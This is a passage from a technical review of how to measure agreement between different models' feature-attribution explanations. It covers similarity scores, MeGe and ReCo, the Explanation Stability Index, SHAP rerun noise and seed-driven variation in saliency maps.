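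| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Top-3 IoU | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Spearman | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Spearman, rescaled | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Cosine | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| SSIM, one window | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

The rank-biased overlap of 0.73 is barely above chance. Correcting for chance does not make the scores agree, because they still measure different things. The average chance score also doesn't show how much chance results vary. Half of all random top-3 sets would match $a$ at least as well as $b$ does, and with six features the standard deviation of a chance Spearman correlation is 0.45.

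The cosine similarity expected by chance depends on whether attributions can be negative. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) rejects cosine similarity for high-dimensional explanations because random vectors are nearly at right angles. This seems a weak objection for signed attributions, since it only means that unrelated ones score close to zero. Attributions that are never negative are a greater problem because unrelated ones can score high. For example, two images of independent noise, uniform between 0 and 1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

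All these chance levels assume that every feature is equally likely to score highly. This isn't true of real heatmaps, because many networks produce coarse maps and photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied the overlap between heatmaps and a doctor's outline of a heart chamber. They measured chance overlap by scoring random maps with the same procedure, instead of calculating it from the outline's area. Chance overlap was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose hearts take up less of the picture. In their DNA study, knowing only where binding sites usually lie multiplied chance overlap by 1.6 to 2. For two networks, a comparable reference would be the similarity between one network's map for one image and the other's map for an unrelated image.

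### When the score decides the verdict

Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times for the same model and loan applicant, each time with a different sample of 100 background records to stand in for hidden features. They then measured how often two runs differed by more than a randomised reference. The share rounded to 0% on a large credit dataset when they used Euclidean distance, but was between 10% and 65%, depending on the model and the sampling method, when they used the IoU of the top three features. Small changes in attribution can reorder features whose scores are close. Some changes affected even the leading feature, which differed in 43% of comparisons for one type of neural network under random sampling.

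Part of the gap may come from the references. The Euclidean distance reference spreads a total attribution of 0.4 at random over the features, whatever the real total for that applicant. If the real total is much smaller, two explanations can hardly be far enough apart to exceed the reference, so the 0% is weak evidence of stability. The ranking reference perturbs a shared order, so it does not depend on the size of the attributions.

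Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) found a similar conflict when comparing trained networks in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained up to 100 networks per dataset that differed only in their initial weights, kept those within five percentage points of the best accuracy, and compared every pair on the inputs to which both networks gave the same label. In most cases, the average top-$k$ disagreement and the average Euclidean distance differed widely. Which of the two was higher depended on the dataset and the explanation method.

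Similarity scores can also conflict for images. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares heatmaps before and after replacing all of a network's learned weights with random ones. For LIME and a version of SHAP, the Spearman correlation between the two heatmaps was low, but a score that compares the directions of their edges stayed at about 0.86. Both methods assign values to the same patches of the photograph each time, so the patch outlines stay the same even when the values change completely.

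*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) addresses the same problem for maps that predict where people look in a picture, and recommends choosing a score by the purpose of the map. This is good advice for attributions too. If a bank gives applicants three reasons for a refusal, top-3 overlap measures what they would notice. If a radiologist looks at a region of a scan, IoU or Wasserstein distance is more relevant. Researchers should choose the score and $k$ before they see the results.

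Researchers must also combine scores from many inputs, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls the mean the most natural choice. But the mean can hide that the scores fall into two groups. In Han and Kim's DNA study, the overlap with a known binding site for individual sequences was usually close to 0 or 1, and rarely near the average.

### MeGe and ReCo

The scores so far compare two attributions for one input. Other measures summarise the explanations from a set of models across a whole dataset. Most of these treat similarity as desirable, but DFKI, a German AI research centre, points out in its catalogue of such measures that different architectures may learn distinct but equally valid reasons.

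Fel and colleagues wanted to know whether an explanation survives when the network has not seen the image in training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the training data into five parts and train five networks, each without one of the parts.
2. For each image, take the network that did not see it and compare its attribution with those of the other four. The distance is $\delta=1-|\rho|$, with $\rho$ the Spearman correlation.
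3. If both networks classify the image correctly, put the distance in a set $S^{=}$. If only one does, put it in $S^{\neq}$. If both are wrong, discard it.
4. Calculate two scores from these sets.

The first score, mean generalisability or MeGe, turns the average distance between correct networks into a similarity:

$$\text{MeGe}=\frac{1}{1+\text{mean}(S^{=})}$$

The second, relative consistency or ReCo, rests on the idea that two networks that contradict each other should have different explanations. It looks for a threshold $\gamma$ with the distances in $S^{=}$ below it and those in $S^{\neq}$ above it:

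$$\text{ReCo}=\max_\gamma\left[\frac{|\{\delta\in S^{=}:\delta\le\gamma\}|}{|\{\delta\in S:\delta\le\gamma\}|}+\frac{|\{\delta\in S^{\neq}:\delta>\gamma\}|}{|\{\delta\in S:\delta>\gamma\}|}-1\right]$$

Here $S$ combines $S^{=}$ and $S^{\neq}$. Suppose $S^{=}$ contains 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and $S^{\neq}$ contains 0.4 and 0.6. The mean of $S^{=}$ is 0.275, so MeGe is 0.78. The best threshold is 0.5. Four of the five distances at or below it come from $S^{=}$, and the only distance above it comes from $S^{\neq}$, so ReCo is $0.8+1-1=0.8$.

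A MeGe of 1 means that correct networks always rank the pixels in either identical or exactly opposite order, because the distance ignores the sign of the correlation. The lowest possible MeGe is 0.5, for unrelated maps, because the distance cannot exceed 1. Fel and colleagues report values as low as 0.36, so some detail of their calculation must have differed from the description. It is therefore safer to compare their MeGe values with one another than to read them on an absolute scale.

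A ReCo of 1 means that the threshold separates the two sets perfectly, and 0 means that the distances carry no information about whether both networks were right. However, the printed formula is flawed. Fel and colleagues say they are maximising balanced accuracy, which normally divides by the size of each set, but the formula divides by the number of distances on each side of the threshold. If 90% of the distances belong to $S^{=}$ but the single largest belongs to $S^{\neq}$, a threshold just below the largest gives a ReCo of about 0.9, no matter how mixed the rest are.

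The two scores are useful together. A method that ignored the network and always highlighted the centre of the image would have a perfect MeGe but a poor ReCo, because its maps would not change when the networks disagree. Fel and colleagues warn that methods which multiply by the input, such as Integrated Gradients, have a milder version of this problem. These methods give black pixels a score of zero in every network, which can raise MeGe. ReCo assumes that maps should differ when networks disagree, which is questionable because two networks could rely on the same part of an animal and one could still mistake a dog for a wolf.

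The main drawback of MeGe is that it requires training five networks. Its result also describes a training procedure rather than two particular models a hospital might be choosing between. Any two of the five networks share only three of the five parts of the data, so MeGe can't separate the effect of different training data from any effect of chance in training.

### Telling two models apart by their explanations

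Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, ask whether a classifier can recognise which model an attribution came from. They compute both models' attributions for the same inputs and label each with its model. A logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, then learns to predict the label. If its accuracy for models $i$ and $j$ is $M_{ij}$, the consistency of a group of models is

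$$C=1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(i,j)}2\,|M_{ij}-0.5|$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of pairs. A consistency of 1 means that the classifier does no better than guessing, and 0 means that it is always right. For two networks that read handwritten digits and differed only in their seed, the accuracy was 0.973, which gives a consistency of 0.05.

Watson and colleagues also considered standard statistical tests for whether two samples come from the same distribution. Every comparison of two different networks gave a p-value that rounded to zero, so the tests could show that explanations differed but not which architecture had the more consistent ones. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL divergence, required estimating the whole distribution of attributions. Logistic regression is easier to apply and takes only one regression per pair of models, though ten models make 45 pairs.

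The measure is very sensitive to small but regular differences. If one model always gives a certain pixel a score of 0.010 and the other always gives it 0.011, a classifier can in principle separate the two models' explanations perfectly. Consistency is then 0, even though the heatmaps look the same and have a cosine similarity close to 1.

Consistency can also miss large differences, because it compares the models' overall collections of attributions instead of comparing their attributions for each input. Suppose the inputs fall into two groups of equal size. Model 1 gives the first group the attribution (1, 0) and the second group (0, 1), and model 2 does the reverse. The models' attributions differ completely for every input, but the two collections are identical. No classifier could do better than guessing which model an attribution came from, so consistency is 1.

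Another concern is that Watson and colleagues calculate the accuracy in the formula on the logistic regression's training data. A linear classifier with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. An attribution heatmap of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, so with fewer heatmaps than that, consistency could be 0 for two models that do not differ systematically. Using accuracy on held-out heatmaps would avoid this.

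### The Explanation Stability Index

Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) combine several of the basic scores in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*. They study networks that keep adjusting to new, unlabelled microscope images after deployment, and compare each network's heatmaps before and after the adjustment. The same calculation would work for two separate models.

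They first resize both maps to 224 by 224 pixels and rescale each so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The index is the average of six terms:

$$\text{ESI}=\tfrac16\left[\text{SSIM}+\cos+\tfrac{\rho+1}{2}+\text{IoU}_{20\%}+(1-\text{KL}_n)+(1-W_n)\right]$$

The IoU measures the overlap between the brightest 20% of pixels in each explanation. $\text{KL}_n$ is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions, and $W_n$ is the Wasserstein distance. Both have a fixed cap so that they run from 0 to 1, and the index subtracts each from 1 so that a higher value always means more stable.

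An index of 1 means that the maps are identical after rescaling. Unrelated maps score above 0, because an index of 0 requires every term to be at its worst. For two images of uniform noise, SSIM is about 0, cosine 0.75, rescaled Spearman 0.5 and IoU 0.11. These four terms contribute 0.23 to the index, and the two distances can add as much as 0.33 more, depending on the caps, so unrelated maps could reach an index of 0.5 by chance.

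Rescaling can also make signed attribution maps look similar when they highlight different pixels. Suppose two maps of 100 pixels are zero everywhere except that each has one pixel at 1 and one at −1, at four different positions in total. Their cosine similarity is 0. Rescaling each map to the range from 0 to 1 turns every zero into 0.5, which raises the cosine similarity to 0.98 because both maps now have the value 0.5 at 96 pixels.

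The index requires only a copy of the original network and two attributions for each image, with no labels or extra training. Bahumanya and colleagues propose logging such a score in deployment as a sign that a network may no longer use the same visual evidence. They caution against treating it as a clinical safety score. Networks whose main layers stay frozen score 1.000 even when their performance falls.

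The six terms have equal weight so as not to favour any adaptation method. Changing the balance between the similarity terms and the distance terms did not change the ranking of the methods. This check did not vary the weights within each group. Two terms in the same group, such as SSIM and top-20% IoU, can respond quite differently when a highlight moves, so it is best to report the six terms alongside their average.

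## Telling a change in the model from a change in the explanation method

Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP more than once on the same model and got different explanations for the same loan applicant. If they had run it once on each of two models, they could easily have attributed the difference to the models. Any measured disagreement between two models' explanations combines real differences between the models with variation from the explanation method.

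A method can add noise or bias. Noise changes from run to run, as with SHAP's random background records. Bias stays the same whatever the model, like the outlines of the image patches that LIME scores. Suppose the attribution for model $m$ is

$$a_m = s_m + b + e_m$$

where $s_m$ depends on the model, $b$ is a bias common to all models, and $e_m$ is independent noise that averages zero. If the noise has total variance $v_m$, the expected squared distance between the attributions of two models is

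$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a_1-a_2\|^2=\|s_1-s_2\|^2+v_1+v_2$$

Two runs of the method on model 1 have an expected squared distance of $2v_1$, and two runs on model 2 have $2v_2$. The average of these is $v_1+v_2$, so we can measure the noise by rerunning the method on each model, then subtract it from the squared distance between the models. If the squared distance is 0.05 between models and averages 0.02 between reruns on the same model, 0.03 comes from the models.

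Noise makes two models look less alike, but bias can make them look more alike. If $s_1=(1,0)$ and $s_2=(0,1)$, their cosine similarity is 0, and adding a bias of (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995. Rerunning the method doesn't reveal this, because the bias is the same every time.

### Rerunning the method on one model

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM give the same attribution every time for a fixed network and input, so they have no noise to measure. SHAP is also deterministic for the logistic regression models that Bensmail used to classify tumours, so any variation between their SHAP explanations came from the models.

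For methods that involve chance, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, estimate how far down a ranking of features a reader can trust the order. They took 50 inputs from each of four datasets and ran every method 50 times per input on the same model, giving a distribution of scores for each feature. Their measure is the largest $k$ for which the distributions of any two features in the top $k$ are at least a chosen distance apart. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and is 0.81 for two bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart.

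When the model was a random forest, SHAP's scores on two of the datasets were practically identical in every run, and LIME's trustworthy ranking was shorter than SHAP's for every input. Another method, DiCE, looks for changes to the input that would alter the decision. On one dataset, its trustworthy ranking was as short as a random baseline's, or shorter, for 82% of inputs.

SHAP was much more stable here than in the study by Hwang and colleagues, probably because Conti and colleagues used one background dataset throughout, while Hwang and colleagues drew a new sample of background records for each run. Reruns only measure randomness from the sources that the experimenter allows to vary.

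Variation between reruns of the explanation method also limits how closely two models' attributions can agree. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) derives this limit for language models that answer yes/no questions about a passage, with an attribution for each sentence. If two runs on one model correlate at 0.9 and two runs on another at 0.8, the squared correlation between the models cannot exceed 0.72 on average, even if they rely on exactly the same sentences. In practice, this variation explained almost none of the gap between the observed agreement and 1.

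To measure how much two models' attributions agree regardless of what the sentences say, *Surrogate Fidelity* shuffles one model's attributions among sentences that match on properties unrelated to their content and on the answers the models gave. The shuffled attributions still had a squared correlation of 0.175 with the other model's attributions for the median pair of models. Reruns alone would not have revealed this agreement. The real attributions agreed better than the shuffled ones for every pair.

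### Separating SHAP's randomness from the model's

Hwang and colleagues gave the model and SHAP separate random seeds. They measured the effect of training by retraining the model with different seeds while keeping the SHAP settings fixed, and the effect of SHAP by keeping one trained model and redrawing only the background records. They tested five kinds of model, two of them neural networks, on four datasets.

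Retraining generally changed the explanations more than resampling did on the two small datasets (392 and 988 records), but resampling changed them more on the two large ones (about 45,000 records each). Hwang and colleagues suggest that models trained on little data vary more from one training run to the next. If someone compared two retrained networks on one of the large datasets, using one SHAP run for each, SHAP's noise could outweigh the difference between the networks.

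The result for German Credit (988 records) is less secure than the one for Diabetes (392 records). German Credit has 16 features, which form 65,536 possible subsets. SHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of them, and the seed did not control which ones, so some of the variation between retrained models may come from SHAP's sampling. Diabetes has eight features, few enough for SHAP to evaluate every subset.

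To build a randomised reference for rankings, Hwang and colleagues generated two scrambled copies of one ranking. Each pair of features that a copy reverses multiplies that copy's probability by $q$. They tried values of $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5 and used the smallest average distance between copies as the threshold.

For top-3 lists, any change exceeds this threshold. On German Credit the threshold was 0.298, and replacing one of the three features gives a distance of 0.5 (one minus the IoU). The reported percentages therefore show how often the top three changed. For the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, SHAP's randomness alone changed the top three in 28% and 30% of comparisons on the small datasets, and in 24% and 49% on the large ones.

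A confident prediction could still have an unstable explanation. The FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no two of the five SHAP runs had the same top three features. Loan size ranked anywhere from first to sixth. This applicant was an extreme case, and for the median applicant, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

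More background data reduces the noise but takes more computing time. On the large dataset where the figure was 49%, raising the sample from 100 to 1,600 records lowered it to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training records lowered it to about zero. Explaining the 9,000 test records of one large dataset once, with 100 background records, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

A remedy that needs less computation is to summarise the training data by 100 cluster centres. This made SHAP much more consistent between runs, but its explanations were often far from those that used all the training data as background. For decision trees on one large dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data version in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples. Changing the background changes what SHAP measures, so this difference isn't necessarily an error. But low variation between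 reruns is not evidence that a shortcut gives the same result as the full calculation.

Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks used to study language models, have a similar problem. They learn to describe a model's internal activity using a few "features" at a time from a large dictionary. Retraining the autoencoder changes these features even when the language model stays fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 recurred with a different seed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, matched 91.8% in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found no uniform trend with dictionary size across three other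 language models. Agreement between runs can also be an artefact. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, report that one type of autoencoder had looked stable because every run started from the same dictionary.

### Comparing the same inputs and the same answers

If two networks give an image different labels, their heatmaps usually explain the scores of different classes, so differences between the maps are unsurprising. Many researchers therefore compare only inputs that both models classify correctly, or at least label the same way. But these inputs are easier than average, and the comparison leaves out the cases where the models disagree, which may be the ones where a doctor most wants an explanation.

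When importances are averaged over a test set, the models also need to share that test set. Caraker and colleagues first split the data into training and test records separately for each model, and found that the order of 37% of feature pairs was unstable across models. When all the models used the same split, the share fell to 23%. They attribute the difference to the changing test sets. But the separate splits also gave the models different training data, so some of the extra instability may come from real differences between the models.

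### Using several methods

Bias in one explanation method is easier to spot if a second method gives a different result. Researchers can compare the models with each method separately and then check whether the methods lead to the same conclusion, as Bensmail does with SHAP and LIME.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes, using four copies of each network that differ only in their random seed. Under a gradient method, two copies had the same most important stop about half the time. Integrated Gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, gave almost the same figure. The disagreement between copies is therefore unlikely to come from one method's formula, though all three methods work backwards through the network and could share a weakness.

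### Three chest X-ray networks

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found that two explanation methods gave conflicting results. They took three convolutional networks that could already classify ordinary photographs (DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3) and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They trained only the final layer for ten passes through the X-rays, then fine-tuned the whole network for ten more. After fine-tuning, the AUCs were 0.995 for DenseNet201 and 0.998 for the other two.

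Elangovan and Ting then measured how much each network's heatmaps changed between the eighth and nineteenth passes, but did not compare heatmaps across architectures. They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points, so no heatmap could change because the predicted label had changed.

They used two variants of Grad-CAM. Like Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ gives each grid in a late layer a single weight, but it calculates that weight with higher-order derivatives. LayerCAM weights each cell of a grid by that cell's own gradient. They rescaled each heatmap to between 0 and 1, kept the area above 0.2, and calculated the IoU of the areas before and after fine-tuning.

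| Class | Weight | DenseNet201, LayerCAM | InceptionV3, LayerCAM | DenseNet201, Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.235 | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| COVID-19 | 0.089 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |
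| Weighted average | | 0.699 | 0.777 | 0.690 | 0.643 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, scoring 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201, but with Grad-CAM++ DenseNet201 led with 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, scoring 0.519 and 0.383 respectively. Both methods are deterministic and were applied to the same networks and images, so the reversal comes from the change of method, not from noise or a difference in the networks.

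In this reversal, however, DenseNet201's lead is better supported than InceptionV3's. The table's weights are meant to stop common classes from dominating, but they apply to class averages, which already count each class once, so tuberculosis, with 4% of the test images, supplies more than half of the total. If all five classes count equally, InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.032, and DenseNet201's lead with Grad-CAM++ grows from 0.047 to 0.114. In the paper's own significance tests, which seem to count every image equally, the LayerCAM gap is 0.019 and the effect is rated negligible. The safer conclusion is that the two networks are close with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 is clearly ahead with Grad-CAM++.

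The ranking also depends on the similarity score. Elangovan and Ting report the correlation between the heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, and with either explanation method it ranks the three networks in the opposite order from IoU. ResNet50V2, the least stable network by IoU, has the highest correlation with both methods (0.403 and 0.506). The two scores may disagree because a diffuse heatmap covers much of the image at a threshold of 0.2, so the areas overlap heavily even if the brightest spots move. The paper's title attributes stability to a model and a method, but on this evidence it should also include the score.

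### Does a claim about stability need several methods?

Elangovan and Ting argue that anyone who calls a model's explanations stable should name the explanation method, just as anyone who calls a result statistically significant should name the test. They want papers that make general claims about stability to use at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. They also want makers of medical devices to tell regulators which method they use, and to revalidate the device if they change the method.

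One of the three objections they answer is that a single explanation method is enough if it suits the network and the task. They reply that there are no agreed rules for matching methods to networks, and that InceptionV3's good result with LayerCAM did not carry over to Grad-CAM++. This is a convincing argument against general claims based on one method. But a hospital that shows its doctors only LayerCAM heatmaps mainly needs to know how stable those heatmaps are.

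Elangovan and Ting argue that changes in the explanation matter even if the predictions stay accurate, because doctors may lose trust in a system that highlights different parts of the lung for the same disease. They also read the changes as a sign that the network has reorganised its internal representations. That is harder to establish from heatmaps, because how stable they look depends so much on the explanation method.

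The third objection is that explanation methods measure different things, so they ought to disagree. Elangovan and Ting partly accept this and say it is why one method can't support a general claim. But the objection also weakens their advice to prefer DenseNet201, whose average changed by only 1.3% between methods, over InceptionV3, whose average fell by 17.3%. If LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ measure different things, similar results from both don't make a network's explanations better. DenseNet201 was also the least accurate of the three networks after fine-tuning, at 93.6% against 97.3% for the others.

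The study covers one dataset and two closely related methods. The warning is stronger because even two variants of Grad-CAM can disagree this much, but we still don't know whether either network would do better under SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Elangovan and Ting hypothesise that DenseNet201 is consistent because each of its layers receives the output of all earlier ones. A simpler possibility is that it had less left to learn, since its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was already 0.935 before fine-tuning, while InceptionV3's was 0.767. The study also reports on only one trained network per architecture, so the differences could come from chance in training.

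## Retraining the same network with a different random seed

Researchers measure the effect of chance alone by training the same architecture on the same data repeatedly, with different random seeds.

### Chest X-rays and handwritten digits

In an early comparison of this kind, Watson and colleagues (2022) took DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that could already classify ordinary photographs, and fine-tuned it several times on 77,483 chest X-rays to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid. Mean accuracy was 75.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The networks' SHAP attributions had a consistency of 0.33, on a scale where 0 means that a linear classifier can always tell which network an attribution came from. By their formula, the classifier picked the right network about 83% of the time. With Integrated Gradients, consistency was 0.17 and the classifier was right about 92% of the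 time.

The paper's abstract gives an average of 33% for identical models with different training set-ups, but this is the SHAP figure for the X-ray networks. Most of the handwritten-digit networks scored much lower.

| Model | Task | Accuracy | SHAP consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| Three DenseNet-121s that vote | X-rays | 80.8% | 0.34 |
| Fully connected network | Digits | 98.1% | 0.07 |
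| Small convolutional network | Digits | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | 99.4% | 0.00 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 99.1% | 0.22 |
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94.1% | 0.94 |

High accuracy did not bring high consistency. ResNet18 had the best accuracy in the table and the worst consistency. The support vector machine, an older type of classifier, had the lowest accuracy on digits and by far the best consistency. Its training problem has a single best solution, so changing the seed has little effect. It also serves as a control for SHAP's own randomness, which can't have been large if two support vector machines were so hard to tell apart.

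Watson and colleagues argue that the inconsistency comes from the networks, not the explanation methods. They note that two standard measures of explanation quality were only weakly correlated with consistency (0.4 and −0.3). The support vector machine is better evidence for this than the correlations. When they compared pairs of digit networks layer by layer, the final layers were very similar but the convolutional layers were not, which fits the idea that the networks reach similar outputs in different ways.

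Two heatmaps can have low consistency without looking different. In the paper's X-ray examples, the heatmaps differed both over the lungs and heart and in the background.

### Noise in image gradients

In 2023, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured the size of the differences. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten distinct classes, and the copies reached accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each photograph they averaged the 30 attribution maps to get a mean map $\mu$, and calculated the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two:

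$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

For plain gradients the ratio was 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70% larger than the part they had in common.

The ratio also gives a rough estimate of how similar two of the networks' maps would be. If each map is $\mu$ plus independent noise, the expected product of two maps is $\|\mu\|^2$, and the expected squared length of each is $\|\mu\|^2+\|\sigma\|^2$. Their cosine similarity is then about

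$$\frac{\text{SNR}^2}{1+\text{SNR}^2}$$

The table applies this formula to the results for ResNet18 on Imagenette.

| Explanation method | SNR | Approximate cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

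The low values are slightly too high, because averaging 30 maps of pure noise would still leave an SNR of about 0.18.

Woerl and colleagues suggest last-layer Grad-CAM for people who can't train many networks. Its lead in signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is less impressive than it looks, because standard Grad-CAM maps are never negative, and non-negative maps can have a high SNR by chance. Independent noise, uniform between 0 and 1, has an SNR of 1.73, while last-layer Grad-CAM scored only 1.59 on CIFAR-10 for networks with the same architecture.

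Woerl and colleagues point out that a method that is very specific to the features a model uses could make differences between models more visible, so SHAP's last place does not make it a bad method. They are concerned with scientists who use a heatmap to learn about the world, for whom anything that depends on the seed is noise. But the same variation may be accurate information for someone who wants to know how one network decides.

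The signal-to-noise ratio differed between classes of photograph, but Woerl and colleagues found no correlation between the ratio and prediction quality. In further tests on small pictures of clothing, noise decreased with network width and increased with depth. Adding nonlinear steps caused the largest drop in the ratio. The simplest networks, whose training has no separate local optima, had the least noise.

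Despite the paper's title, initial weights may cause only a small part of the noise. In one experiment the ratio was 0.69 when both the initial weights and the order of the batches varied, and 0.83 when all the networks started from the same weights. Suppose the signal has a squared length of 1. The total noise variance in the first case is then $1/0.694^2=2.08$. Let $V$ be the part due to initial weights. When the initial weights are fixed, their effect is the same in every network, so it moves from the noise to the mean map:

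$$\frac{1+V}{2.08-V}=0.83^2$$

This gives $V\approx0.25$, or about an eighth of the total. The estimate is rough because both ratios are averages over many photographs, but it suggests that starting such networks from the same initial weights would not make their heatmaps reproducible.

### Initial weights, data order and dropout

Apicella and colleagues separated the sources of chance more systematically. They used three tabular datasets and two sets of images:

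- ISOLET has 617 acoustic measurements of people saying the names of letters.
- Optical Digits has 64 values for each handwritten digit.
- Waveform has 21 measurements of artificial signals.
- Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing.
- CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

The study used networks with two hidden layers for the tabular data and ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, for the images. It trained them in pools of 100. In one pool only the initial weights differed, in another only the order of the data, in a third only the units that dropout switched off, and in a fourth all three. The study repeated this with four batch sizes and trained 8,000 networks in total.

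The table shows mean accuracy and its standard deviation, in percent, for batches of 32.

| What varied | ISOLET | Optical Digits | Waveform | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 86.2 ± 1.6 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 84.5 ± 1.3 | 93.0 ± 0.2 | 86.7 ± 0.3 |
| Data order | 86.4 ± 1.2 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 1.2 | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 86.6 ± 0.3 |
| Dropout | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 1.0 | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 86.8 ± 0.3 |
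| All three | 86.4 ± 1.5 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 84.3 ± 1.2 | 93.1 ± 0.2 | 86.7 ± 0.4 |

On ISOLET, mean accuracy is about 86% whichever source of randomness varies between networks, but the agreement between their explanations differs. Apicella and colleagues computed attributions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. They measured top-$k$ overlap between networks that gave an input the same label, for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. On the tabular data, overlap was generally lowest between networks that differed in their initial weights or in every source of randomness. It was higher between networks that differed only in data order or dropout. This ordering was broadly the same for every explanation method, batch size and cutoff. They chart the overlaps without listing the values, and their conclusions are about the ordering, not the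 size of the gaps.

The source of chance mattered much less for the images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar basic visual features from any starting point. They add that their experiment can't test this, because they used one type of network for tables and another for images. The result is at least compatible with what happens in ResNet18, where initial weights seem to cause a small share of the noise.

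Retraining an image network with a different random seed can produce very different explanations. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, in several set-ups with three seeds each. It sorts the results into "aligned" explainability, "inverted" explainability and "unexplainability". In one set-up, the three seeds produced one network of each kind.

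Matching networks more closely on accuracy seems to do little to make their image attributions more alike. Apicella and colleagues varied the tolerance from 0.1 to 3 percentage points below the best network's accuracy, and the overlap between image attributions hardly changed. The tolerance applies only to accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether matching on calibration would help.

The tabular result is limited because every network in the data-order and dropout pools started from the same weights, produced by seed 0. Those weights may have been unusual, since on Waveform these pools were 1.3 points (about one standard deviation) less accurate than the pool with varied initial weights. Different starting weights might give a larger or smaller gap in explanation agreement. A developer who retrains a network without fixing any seeds changes the initial weights, data order and dropout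 together, and the pool that varied all three behaved much like the one that varied only the initial weights.

### Predictive disagreement as a warning sign

In experiments by Apicella and colleagues, at least two networks gave different labels to up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, but usually to fewer than 20% of the Fashion-MNIST images.

In the tabular results, changing the initial weights caused both the most predictive disagreement and the least explanation agreement. Changing the data order or dropout generally caused less predictive disagreement and more explanation agreement. The paper does not emphasise this pattern. On ISOLET, mean accuracy did not reveal the differences in explanation agreement. Comparing two networks' predictions case by case may therefore provide information about how similar their explanations are that comparing their accuracy does not.

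This check would be easy, because it only requires running both networks on the same inputs and counting how often their labels differ, without knowing the correct labels. The evidence for it is weak, though. The pool in which everything varied behaves like the pool with varied initial weights, so the pattern is based on a contrast between two groups of pools. The pattern is also much less clear on the images.

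The pattern concerns pools of networks and may not hold for individual inputs. On two of their three datasets, Brunet and colleagues found almost no relationship between varied predictions and inconsistent explanations for individual applicants. Frequent disagreement between two networks could still indicate that their explanations differ in general, even if a disagreement about one patient is weak evidence about the explanations for that patient. A direct test would correlate how often two networks disagree on labels with how much their attributions overlap, across the 4,950 pairs in each pool.

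### Do larger inputs raise chance overlap?

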